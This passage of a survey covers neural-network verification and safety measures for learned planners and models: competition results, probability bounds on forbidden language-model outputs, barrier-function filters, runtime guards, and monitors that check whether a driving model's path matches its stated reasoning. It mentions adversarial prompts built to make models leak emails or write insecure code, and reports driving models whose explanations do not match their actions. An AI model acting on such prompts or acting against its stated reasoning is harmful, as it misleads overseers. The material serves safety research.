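Suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 2, and the verifier must prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. If it bounds each neuron separately, it finds that the first is at most 2 and the second at least 0, so $y$ is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier can then split the inputs at $x = 1$. Up to 1, the second neuron gives zero, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, both neurons are active and $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which proves the claim.

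The best verifiers calculate bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. At worst, each additional neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so large networks are hard to verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition that measures the progress of verification tools. The main track contained 3,373 problems, each with a network, a set of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks, although the tools did not solve every problem about them.

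| Network's task | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying small images with a convolutional network | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

Most language models are transformers. The transformers in the table have only two or three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of even the largest network in the table.

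Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel, classified 84% of small test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could prove that no such change would change the network's correct answer. When the training allowed for changes of up to eight levels, which are still hard to see, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

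Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. An unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and the winner gave one. These counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply, which are less dangerous than false proofs. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate program could check them.

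Defining $X$ is a harder problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. One benchmark in the competition avoids this problem for a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A generative network draws the camera image given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every position and heading within a range. But the proof applies only to images that the generative network can draw, so it does not cover snow on the taxiway if the network never learned to draw it.

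Random numbers are easier to handle, because a verifier can treat them as extra inputs. In another benchmark, a network takes a distance and four random numbers and generates an image of a car at that distance. The verifier checks the result for every value of the random numbers within small ranges. A proof about a diffusion planner could treat the starting noise in the same way. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the proof might cover every value between −7 and 7 and count the remaining probability, about 3 in a trillion for each number, as possible failure. The obstacle is that the network is large and the planner runs it many times to produce one path.

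### BEAVER: bounding the probability that an output breaks a rule

A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, however small. It can therefore produce forbidden text, but one can still prove a limit on how often it does. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves such limits for one prompt at a time.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that verifiers which analyse a network's weights cannot cope with language models. BEAVER leaves the weights alone. It runs the model in the normal way and reads off the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a whole output $s$, made up of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, is then

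$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

BEAVER arranges the outputs in a tree that starts from the empty output. Running the model once on a partial output gives the probability of every one-token extension. When an output is finished, a checking program decides whether it breaks the rule. At any moment, the true probability $P$ that an output keeps the rule satisfies

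$$\sum_{\text{known to keep it}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{known to break it}} \mu(s)$$

The difference between the two limits is the total probability of the items BEAVER has not yet resolved. BEAVER always works on the most probable unresolved item next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method that grows the tree one run at a time can bring every unresolved item below a chosen probability in fewer runs.

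Their worked example is a toy model whose prompt asks for a command that lists all files in a folder. The rule forbids any output that contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes who may use them) or the name of the system's password file. BEAVER stops when every unresolved item has a probability below 0.08. This takes eight runs of the model, after which the tree looks like this:

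| Part of the tree | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | keeps the rule |
| `ls` | 0.18 | keeps the rule |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | keeps the rule |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | breaks the rule |
| everything else | 0.33 | unresolved |

The probability that the model keeps the rule is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

BEAVER could have stopped sooner in this example. Once `rm` appears in a partial output, no later token can remove it, so every continuation breaks the rule. BEAVER can therefore immediately count the whole branches starting with `rm` (probability 0.12) and `chmod` (probability 0.05) as violations, which lowers the upper limit to 0.83 and takes only five runs. Rules like this save work, but BEAVER accepts any rule that a program can check from the finished output. For example, a rule might require medical advice to include an instruction to call an ambulance. A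 partial answer can't break that rule because the instruction may still come, so BEAVER has to follow each answer to its end.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they used 300 prompts with added instructions meant to make the model leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of keeping the rule was below 90%. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky. A method that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled outputs proved this for only 34 prompts and took more than four times as many runs of the model.

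Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder, because the unresolved probability has to become very small. On the coding task, the unresolved probability for the smallest model averaged 25% after about 1,160 runs per prompt and still 15% after about 6,100. BEAVER also discards improbable tokens to save memory and counts their probability as unresolved. In the main coding test, their combined probability averaged 2.4%, so those settings could not normally have shown a failure probability as low as 1 in 10,000. The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, and longer ones would leave more probability unresolved.

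A harmless model can also be hard to certify if it has many ways of saying the same thing. In another test, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a model's written reasoning, then used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer would be toxic. The reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 cases, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one. The model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each too improbable for BEAVER to examine.

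The method suits components with very short outputs. For the earlier planner with three tokens, a single run gives the exact probability of the swerve, even if it is as low as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about three billion draws to rule out a probability higher than that. The result applies to only one scene, so the next camera image needs a new run. Wadhwa and colleagues cover many prompts by drawing them at random, which makes the guarantee statistical again. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email task were risky for every model.

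BEAVER's published guarantees apply to sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, so if the arithmetic is repeatable, a single run shows whether that output follows the rule. The guarantees also depend on the rule itself. Another neural network checked for toxic text, so BEAVER proved how often that network would flag the output, and people might disagree with its classifications.

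### Control barrier functions

A diffusion planner outputs continuous positions, so BEAVER has no tokens to enumerate. Engineers usually add a filter that corrects the planner's output instead of proving properties of the planner. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set.

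Suppose that the state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ stands for the controls, such as steering and braking. The controls must then satisfy

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as $\gamma h$ with a positive constant $\gamma$. Well inside the safe set, $h$ can fall quickly, but it cannot fall at the edge, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

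If the planner's controls $u_{\text{plan}}$ already satisfy the condition, the filter leaves them alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that does:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition}$$

Consider a car that approaches a parked lorry in a straight line. Let $d$ be its distance from the lorry, $v$ its speed and $u$ its acceleration. It can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, and it must stop at least 2 metres short. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop, so a suitable barrier is the distance it has to spare:

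$$h = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

The rate of change of $h$ is $-v - vu/6$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes

$$u \le 6\left(\frac{0.5\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose that the car is moving at 12 metres per second and that the planner's output is always a gentle acceleration of 1.

| Distance from the lorry | Distance to spare, $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration after the filter |
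|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 36 m | 3 | 1 |
| 38 m | 24 m | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 6 m | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 14 m | 0 m | −6 | −6 |

This calculation does not depend on how the planner computed its acceleration. The car would stop in time even if the planner's output were pure noise, so the proof holds for every random draw and for a network of any size.

The proof depends on the car, the road and the lorry. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 14 metres from the lorry hits it at almost 8 metres per second. The proof also assumes that the lorry stays parked, the sensors measure the distance correctly, and the filter acts continuously.

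### Proofs about the denoising process

SafeDiffuser, a 2025 method, adds such a filter to a diffusion planner by applying the barrier condition to the intermediate versions of the path as the planner removes noise. Ku and Lyu, who developed a competing method, object that denoising steps do not correspond to moments in the vehicle's motion. Even if every intermediate path stays within the safe set, this does not prove that the vehicle can follow the finished one. For example, consecutive waypoints might lie on opposite sides of a parked van. Both positions are safe, but the vehicle cannot jump from one to the other.

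Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault and propose an alternative in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*. They add that correcting intermediate paths takes a lot of computing. If a path has 80 positions and the planner takes 10 denoising steps, the filter has to solve 800 small optimisation problems for every plan.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeGuard*, also act on the denoising process, but they prove something about the finished path. They define a function $\ell$ that is zero for a path that avoids all obstacles and positive for one that does not. During denoising, they push the path in the direction

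$$-\gamma(t)\,\nabla \ell(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy path and $t$ counts down to zero. The strength of the push, $\gamma(t)$, grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the finished path is safe with probability 1, whatever the random noise.

The proof applies to an idealised process that moves continuously and uses the exact function $\ell$. A real planner takes a limited number of steps with a limited push, and must estimate $\ell$ from sensor data with another neural network. BridgeGuard also fits a smooth curve to the path and corrects that curve, so the waypoints do not move independently. Qiu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not directly extend to this practical version.

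They assume, among other things, that the push is strong enough, on average, whenever the path breaks the constraint. This is a demanding assumption for obstacles because their formula uses eighth powers, which make the push halfway between an obstacle's edge and its centre about 255 times weaker than at the edge. In the idealised process, an unlimited $\gamma$ can make up for this, but a real planner might finish before a waypoint has left the obstacle.

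Even so, BridgeGuard improved both planners that Qiu and colleagues tried on a simulated driving benchmark, raising the success rate from 75.0% to 76.4% for one and from 58.2% to 74.1% for the other. Success requires more than avoiding collisions, so these rates do not contradict the theorem. They are test evidence that the method helps, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

### PC-Diffuser: a proof about the vehicle's motion

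Ku and Lyu's own method, PC-Diffuser (March 2026), applies the barrier condition to the motion the vehicle would carry out. At each denoising step, a controller calculates the steering and acceleration that a simple vehicle model would use to follow the current estimate of the clean path. The filter then goes through the resulting motion moment by moment and changes the speed wherever the condition requires it. It does not change the steering, so the vehicle keeps roughly to its intended route but may reach each point later. PC-Diffuser then adds noise to the corrected path and continues denoising, so the planner can adapt to the correction.

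The barrier is the distance between two line segments, one along the middle of each vehicle, minus a margin. With the steering fixed, Ku and Lyu write its rate of change as

$$\dot{h} = c\,v$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $c$ depends on the positions and headings. If $c$ is positive or zero, any speed satisfies the condition. If $c$ is negative, a speed of zero does. The filter therefore always has at least one acceptable choice, which is to stop.

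Ku and Lyu tested it in nuPlan, a simulator based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. The other simulated vehicles adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. Ku and Lyu used all 68 scenes in one of nuPlan's standard test sets where a planner called DiffusionPlanner had collided, about 7% of the set. They added different safety methods to the same planner. nuPlan's overall score, from 0 to 1, covers progress, comfort and staying on the road as well as collisions.

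| Safety method | Collision rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 |
| SafeDiffuser (three versions) | 79–89% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Barrier condition in an optimiser that may also steer | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| Steering the denoising away from other vehicles, without a proof | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

The 100% rate comes from how Ku and Lyu chose the scenes. DiffusionPlanner starts from random noise, so with new noise it might have avoided some of these collisions by luck. But the other methods collided in at least 74% of cases, so luck probably explains only a small part of PC-Diffuser's improvement. PC-Diffuser also raised the overall score from 0.83 to 0.88 on the whole test set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a separate set of 280 difficult scenes.

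Ku and Lyu removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Without the controller that makes the motion physically possible, the collision rate on the 68 scenes rose to 21.32%. With a single correction at the end of denoising instead of repeated correction, it was 16.91%. Repeated correction takes five times as long as the original planner and produces only two plans a second, so a vehicle moving at 12 metres per second travels 6 metres between plans. The single correction takes 1.5 times as long as the original planner.

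### Why collisions remained

Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining 10.29% to the simulator, whose vehicles sometimes surround the planner's vehicle and make a collision unavoidable. They do not analyse the collisions one by one, so this explanation is hard to check. The method also departs from its proof in several ways, any of which could allow a collision.

The most important gap is that the proof does not cover the motion of other vehicles. The formula $\dot{h} = c\,v$ contains only the speed of the planner's own vehicle, so it implies that the distance stops shrinking when that vehicle stops. But if another car drives towards the stopped vehicle at 5 metres per second, the distance still shrinks by 5 metres every second. The filter can respond to other vehicles' movement because it uses their predicted positions at each future moment, but these predictions come from the same diffusion model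 as the path and may be wrong. This gap fits Ku and Lyu's explanation, since stopping does not protect a vehicle that others drive into.

The filter also works in discrete steps, whereas the proof assumes it acts continuously. When the filter cannot satisfy the condition, the implementation allows a violation at a penalty, and the guarantee no longer applies. Ku and Lyu found that these violations became rarer as denoising went on.

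The correction as Ku and Lyu write it also sets no limit on braking. Suppose the filter applies a similar rule to the parked lorry, with a 2-metre margin and $\gamma = 0.5$, but controls the speed directly. At 12 metres from the lorry, the highest allowed speed is $0.5 \times (12 - 2) = 5$ metres per second. If the filter first takes account of the lorry at that point, with the car moving at 12 metres per second, it has to cut the speed by 7 metres per second in one step. With steps of a tenth of a second, that means braking at about seven times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can do. The barrier in the earlier table avoids this problem because it includes the stopping distance.

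PC-Diffuser may well respond late to another vehicle, because it applies the condition only to road users that it predicts will come close to the path of the vehicle it controls. If the planner wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stay on the pavement, the filter leaves the cyclist out. Such omissions probably did not cause most of the collisions in the test, because the collision rate rose slightly, to 11.76%, when Ku and Lyu applied the condition to every road user. The overall score also fell, to 0.47, because the vehicle became too cautious.

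### Reachability and worst-case neighbours

A proof can include the motion of other vehicles if it assumes the worst about them. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DualShield*, do this with reachability analysis, which works out in advance which situations can still end safely. For two vehicles with relative state $x$, they calculate

$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\,\inf_{u_h}\,\min_{\tau}\; l\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

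where $l$ is the distance between the vehicles, $u$ the controls of the planner's vehicle and $u_h$ those of the other driver. $V$ is the smallest distance that will occur if the planner's vehicle does its best to stay clear and the other driver does everything possible to cause a collision. If $V$ is negative, the planner's vehicle cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

Suppose two cars drive in the same lane at 12 metres per second. The front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in 9 metres, while the car behind can brake at only 6 metres per second squared and needs 12 metres. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and the other responds at once, the gap shrinks by 3 metres by the time both stop. $V$ is therefore 17 if the gap starts at 20 metres, but if it starts at 2 metres, the car behind is not guaranteed to stop in time.

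DualShield uses $V$ twice. During denoising, it penalises paths that lead to negative values of $V$, which makes the planner favour safer ones. It then uses $V$ as the barrier function in a filter on the control the vehicle is about to carry out. This filter assumes the other driver will take the most dangerous action possible at that moment, so a vehicle does not count as safe merely because it has stopped.

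Assuming the worst about other drivers can make driving impossible. On a narrow road, an oncoming car passes within two metres and could swerve at any time. If the proof had to cover every possible swerve, the vehicle could never use that road. The designer therefore has to assume limits on what other drivers will do, and the guarantee does not hold when a driver exceeds them.

DualShield also calculates $V$ for one other vehicle at a time. A car might be able to avoid the vehicle in front by braking and the vehicle behind by accelerating, but it can't do both at once. In such cases the filter can relax its condition at a penalty, as PC-Diffuser's can, so the guarantee may not hold when traffic is most dangerous. Some designs switch to a backup controller instead.

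Jang and colleagues address the problem of discrete steps by stating their safety condition directly for motion in steps, since their planner produces one step at a time. If the filter finds an acceptable control at every step, the vehicle stays safe in their model of its motion. They do not prove that the filter will always find one. PC-Diffuser's proof establishes that an acceptable control exists, but only by leaving out braking limits and the motion of other vehicles.

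### What remains to be tested

With a correct proof about a filter, harm can occur only if one of the assumptions fails:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \Pr(\text{at least one assumption fails})$$

The planner's randomness does not appear on the right because the proof already covers every output. Engineers still have to test the braking distance, sensor accuracy, filter timing and the behaviour of other road users. They have long experience in measuring brakes and can do so on a wet test track without involving the neural network. The behaviour of other road users is harder to measure because it varies from place to place and may change in response to the vehicle.

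The assumptions also limit how strict a claim the proof can support. If one in 1,000 emergency stops happens on a road more slippery than the designer assumed, the proof alone cannot show that fewer than one in 1,000 emergency stops ends in a collision.

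## Tests of runtime guards, redundancy and human supervision

The filters in the previous section are runtime guards. A runtime guard is a separate part, simpler than the learned component, that checks each action the component proposes and can block, correct or replace it before the vehicle carries it out. Trials of these guards give some idea of how often the assumptions behind the proofs fail.

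### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call one common design the Simplex architecture. As *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, it pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. In the vehicle with the learned planner, it might work like this:

1. The planner proposes a path.
2. A monitor predicts where the vehicle and other road users will be over the next few seconds, and checks whether the path leads to a collision.
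3. If it does, a switch discards the path and gives control to a backup controller, which might simply brake in its lane.
4. The planner goes on proposing paths, which the vehicle ignores. When the monitor has found enough of them safe in a row, the switch returns control to the planner.

Returning control to a planner that samples at random needs care. If a single safe path were enough to regain control, a planner that alternated between safe and unsafe paths could make the vehicle brake and accelerate several times a second.

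The pattern prevents harm only if the monitor detects the danger, the switch acts in time, and the backup still has a safe action left. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, illustrates this with a warehouse robot. (Or runs a company in this field.) The robot needs a clear distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes, and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres, the guard should block the move.

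Each condition can fail on its own. If the robot's map is out of date and shows an empty aisle, the guard will approve the move. If the delay grows to one second, the robot needs 1.85 metres. If the robot first detects the pallet half a metre ahead, it cannot brake in time, because it needs 0.75 metres to stop even without the margin.

### Argus: a guard for driving planners

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a guard of this kind in a driving simulator with three planners, TCP, UniAD and VAD, which are neural networks that turn camera images into a path. None of the three is a language model or a diffusion model, but the guard needs only the planner's finished path, so it could also check paths from those models.

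A separate network builds a map of the surroundings from the camera images. The monitor extrapolates everyone's motion three seconds ahead and enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for errors. If enough of the recent paths look dangerous, a backup takes over. It steers around obstacles and sets its speed with a standard car-following formula. The backup also takes over if the vehicle is about to run a stop signal or has stalled in a dangerous place.

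Wang and colleagues ran each planner on 240 routes, with and without the guard, and averaged five repeats. They also tried the guard with perfect information about the surroundings, taken directly from the simulator. The table shows collisions per kilometre on the 220 shorter routes.

| Planner | No guard | Guard with cameras | Guard with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
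| UniAD | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The guard also raised the share of these routes that the planners finished in time and without a violation, from 14–17% to 33–40%. No planner did this on any of the 20 longer routes, with or without the guard.

The paper's headline figure is that the guard prevented 64% of violations. This figure averages six percentages, covering three types of violation (collisions, ignored stop signals and stalling) on the two sets of routes, so stalling counts as much as collisions. On the shorter routes, the guard prevented 51% of collisions.

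About 36% of the takeovers were false alarms, meaning they did not come within three seconds before a violation. The guard missed only about 6% of violations, but it prevented a much smaller share than it detected, probably because the backup often took over too late or had no safe action left.

With perfect perception, the vehicle committed no violations at stop signs or red lights, but collisions fell only a little further, to about four per kilometre. Wang and colleagues present a guarantee that the vehicle stays safe, or recovers by the next frame, if perception and the model of motion are accurate. Most of the remaining collisions must therefore come from errors in predicting motion or from limits of the backup. The monitor assumes, for instance, that other drivers will keep steering and accelerating as they are now. The backup's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second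 squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, so it may brake too late for an ordinary car.

The monitor took 365 milliseconds per check, nearly all of it to interpret the camera images. It runs alongside the planner without slowing it down, but a vehicle moving at 12 metres per second travels 4.4 metres during each check. The planners also drove very poorly on these deliberately hazardous routes. A guard that halves their collisions might do much less for a planner that rarely crashes, because its remaining errors would probably be harder to detect.

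### Guards for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a guard called AEGIS to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the arm attempted tasks such as picking up a bowl with an obstacle near the target or in the way. The guard increased the share of collision-free episodes by more than 50%. Task success rose by nearly 10%, presumably because an arm that hits something often also fails its task.

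AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle that matters most. An object detector then finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. AEGIS draws one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's hand, and a control barrier function keeps the two apart. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if AEGIS identifies the right one and the ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle.

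The proof covers only collisions between the hand and one obstacle, so the hand could still hit other obstacles, and the rest of the arm could hit any obstacle. AEGIS also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre before fitting the ellipsoid, to remove stray measurements. If the obstacle is long, this could discard the points at its ends, and the ellipsoid would no longer enclose the whole obstacle.

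*VLPSA* (2026) extends the protection to the robot's whole body and any object it is holding. It had a third as many collisions as a version of the VLSA guard, but the arm finished the task without a collision in about the same share of episodes. On one set of tasks, it nearly doubled collision-free success compared with the unguarded model but lowered overall success. Some failures occurred because the model kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the guard would not let it touch. The arm then avoids a collision but doesn't finish the task, which may be acceptable in a factory but not in an operating theatre.

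Runtime guards prevent far fewer collisions when they have to infer obstacle positions from images than when they receive the exact positions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared both kinds of guard on a robot arm. Both reduced collisions, but with images the arm still collided in 46% to 56% of trials on a grabbing task and in 58% to 72% on a wiping task.

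A very simple guard can be enough if the task is simple. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests a guard on software agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. The guard can veto a forward step based on the local geometry and the agent's recent movements. It removed most collision steps for three types of agent, one of them a vision-language-action model. The guard did not reduce task success when the simulator let agents slide along walls, and it increased success when the simulator did not allow sliding. A veto works well here because standing still is nearly always safe indoors, but it would be a poor backup for an aircraft.

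### Checking a driving model's stated reasoning

Some driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red light", before they output a path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum investigated in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) whether a guard could raise an alarm when the path does not match the explanation. They collected 150 explanations and their paths from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator, and judged by hand whether each explanation was reliable, whether the path matched it, and whether the path was safe.

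A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they referred to something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of those were among the 26 mismatches.

The paper's best monitor gives another AI model the explanation and the path, with the path measured relative to the lane, which matters on curves. In one case, the explanation was to move left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the vehicle did move left.

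| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | not measured |

Jev, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of text, was the only AI judge fast enough to check nearly every plan at ten plans a second. DeepSeek could check about one in 38. Jev also raised the most false alarms, but even Opus 5.5 raised an alarm on a fifth of the safe paths. At ten plans a second, that would mean about two false alarms a second, although the researchers chose varied scenes and ordinary driving might cause fewer.

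With a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that pointed to a real mismatch from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. This seems a good trade-off for a vehicle that can tolerate one bad plan.

A more basic problem is that the monitor needs a reliable explanation to compare the path with, and in this experiment people had already removed the unreliable ones. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 cases came with explanations that had been removed, so the monitor was never tested on them. A real vehicle would need to recognise unreliable explanations automatically. Yu and colleagues also ran the monitor on recorded paths, so the alarms did not affect the driving, and nobody yet knows whether acting on them would prevent collisions.

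Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of control systems, favour having a language model set a target, such as a speed, every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller makes corrections every few milliseconds to reach it. If the model's output is late or missing, the controller keeps the previous target. Du and Chan treat a hallucination as an error $\delta$ in the target, which changes the controller's output by at most $L\,|\delta|$ for some constant $L$. This limits the damage only if $\delta$ is itself limited, so a guard still has to reject a target speed of 100 kilometres an hour in a car park. They call their analysis a design template, not a theorem, and describe the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

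### Guards that do not rely on learned perception

Several of these guards use neural networks to locate obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a guard can't provide strong assurance, however carefully engineers verify the rest of it. A guard checks proposed actions against a model of the surroundings, so the check is unreliable if that model is wrong, and nobody understands learned perception well enough to rule out such errors. They conclude that the last layer of protection should consist of conventional parts whose behaviour engineers can explain.

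A runtime guard works well when a conventional sensor can measure the danger. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it is about to leave, and an ordinary autopilot can turn it back, whatever kind of model flies it the rest of the time.

Cars are harder to guard at runtime, and the nearest equivalent they have is automatic emergency braking. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a simple sensor, such as radar, combined with control laws based on vehicle dynamics. Engineers can give strong assurance for it within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake unnecessarily, brake harshly where slowing earlier would have been enough, or cause a collision from behind. It also covers few types of crash. Tests by the American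 Automobile Association found that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

One proposal is to add a layer between the learned planner and the emergency system, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to the highest standard. In a car, the learned planner might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. When the car got close, the emergency system would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer with its own learned perception could treat the box as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. Nobody has to prove that the middle layer is safe, because its only job is to make emergency braking rare.

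The middle layer may, however, share the planner's perception errors. If both use the same perception system, a pedestrian it misses is missing from the input to both. Some recent designs increase this dependence. The guard in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the attention of the model it protects against to identify the object the robot is about to pick up, and then stops treating that object as an obstacle. This saves computation, but if the model targets a glass instead of a cup, the guard could stop protecting the glass. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* that language models used as judges can hallucinate too, so adding one does not remove the problem.

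The guard can be given different sensors from the planner, or at least different perception software, so that the two are less likely to fail in the same scene. Suppose that each fails in one scene in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one scene in 100 million. But if the guard also fails in one in 100 of the scenes where the planner fails, both fail in one scene in a million, 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no feasible test could establish independence, for the same reason that none could establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

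Different sensors also help only if the vehicle combines their data sensibly. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the car classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again and as a bicycle, and its software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that reacted to any solid object on a collision course would not have needed to classify her. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar safety system that ignores an object's type and draws a generous box around it.

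Another approach is to narrow the conditions in which each guard has to work. A car could carry several conventional guards, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and a longer-range camera with speed control for highways, plus a detector that selects the right one. Recognising a highway is much easier than recognising everything on it, though the detector is another part that can fail. The most reliable version is to change the system's task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track, where it has little need for learned perception.

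### Do independently built components fail together?

The case for adding a second planner, or a second model as a guard, depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with human programmers. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without communicating, wrote the same program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar ways of reasoning.

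Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, working through five coding tools, and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

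Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous. Models from different companies made this error in all three languages.

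Using different coding tools hardly reduced the overlap in programs' failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the pairs produced by the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) of those produced by two different tools.

They then let every possible group of three programs vote.

| | One program | Three programs voting |
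|---|---|---|
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

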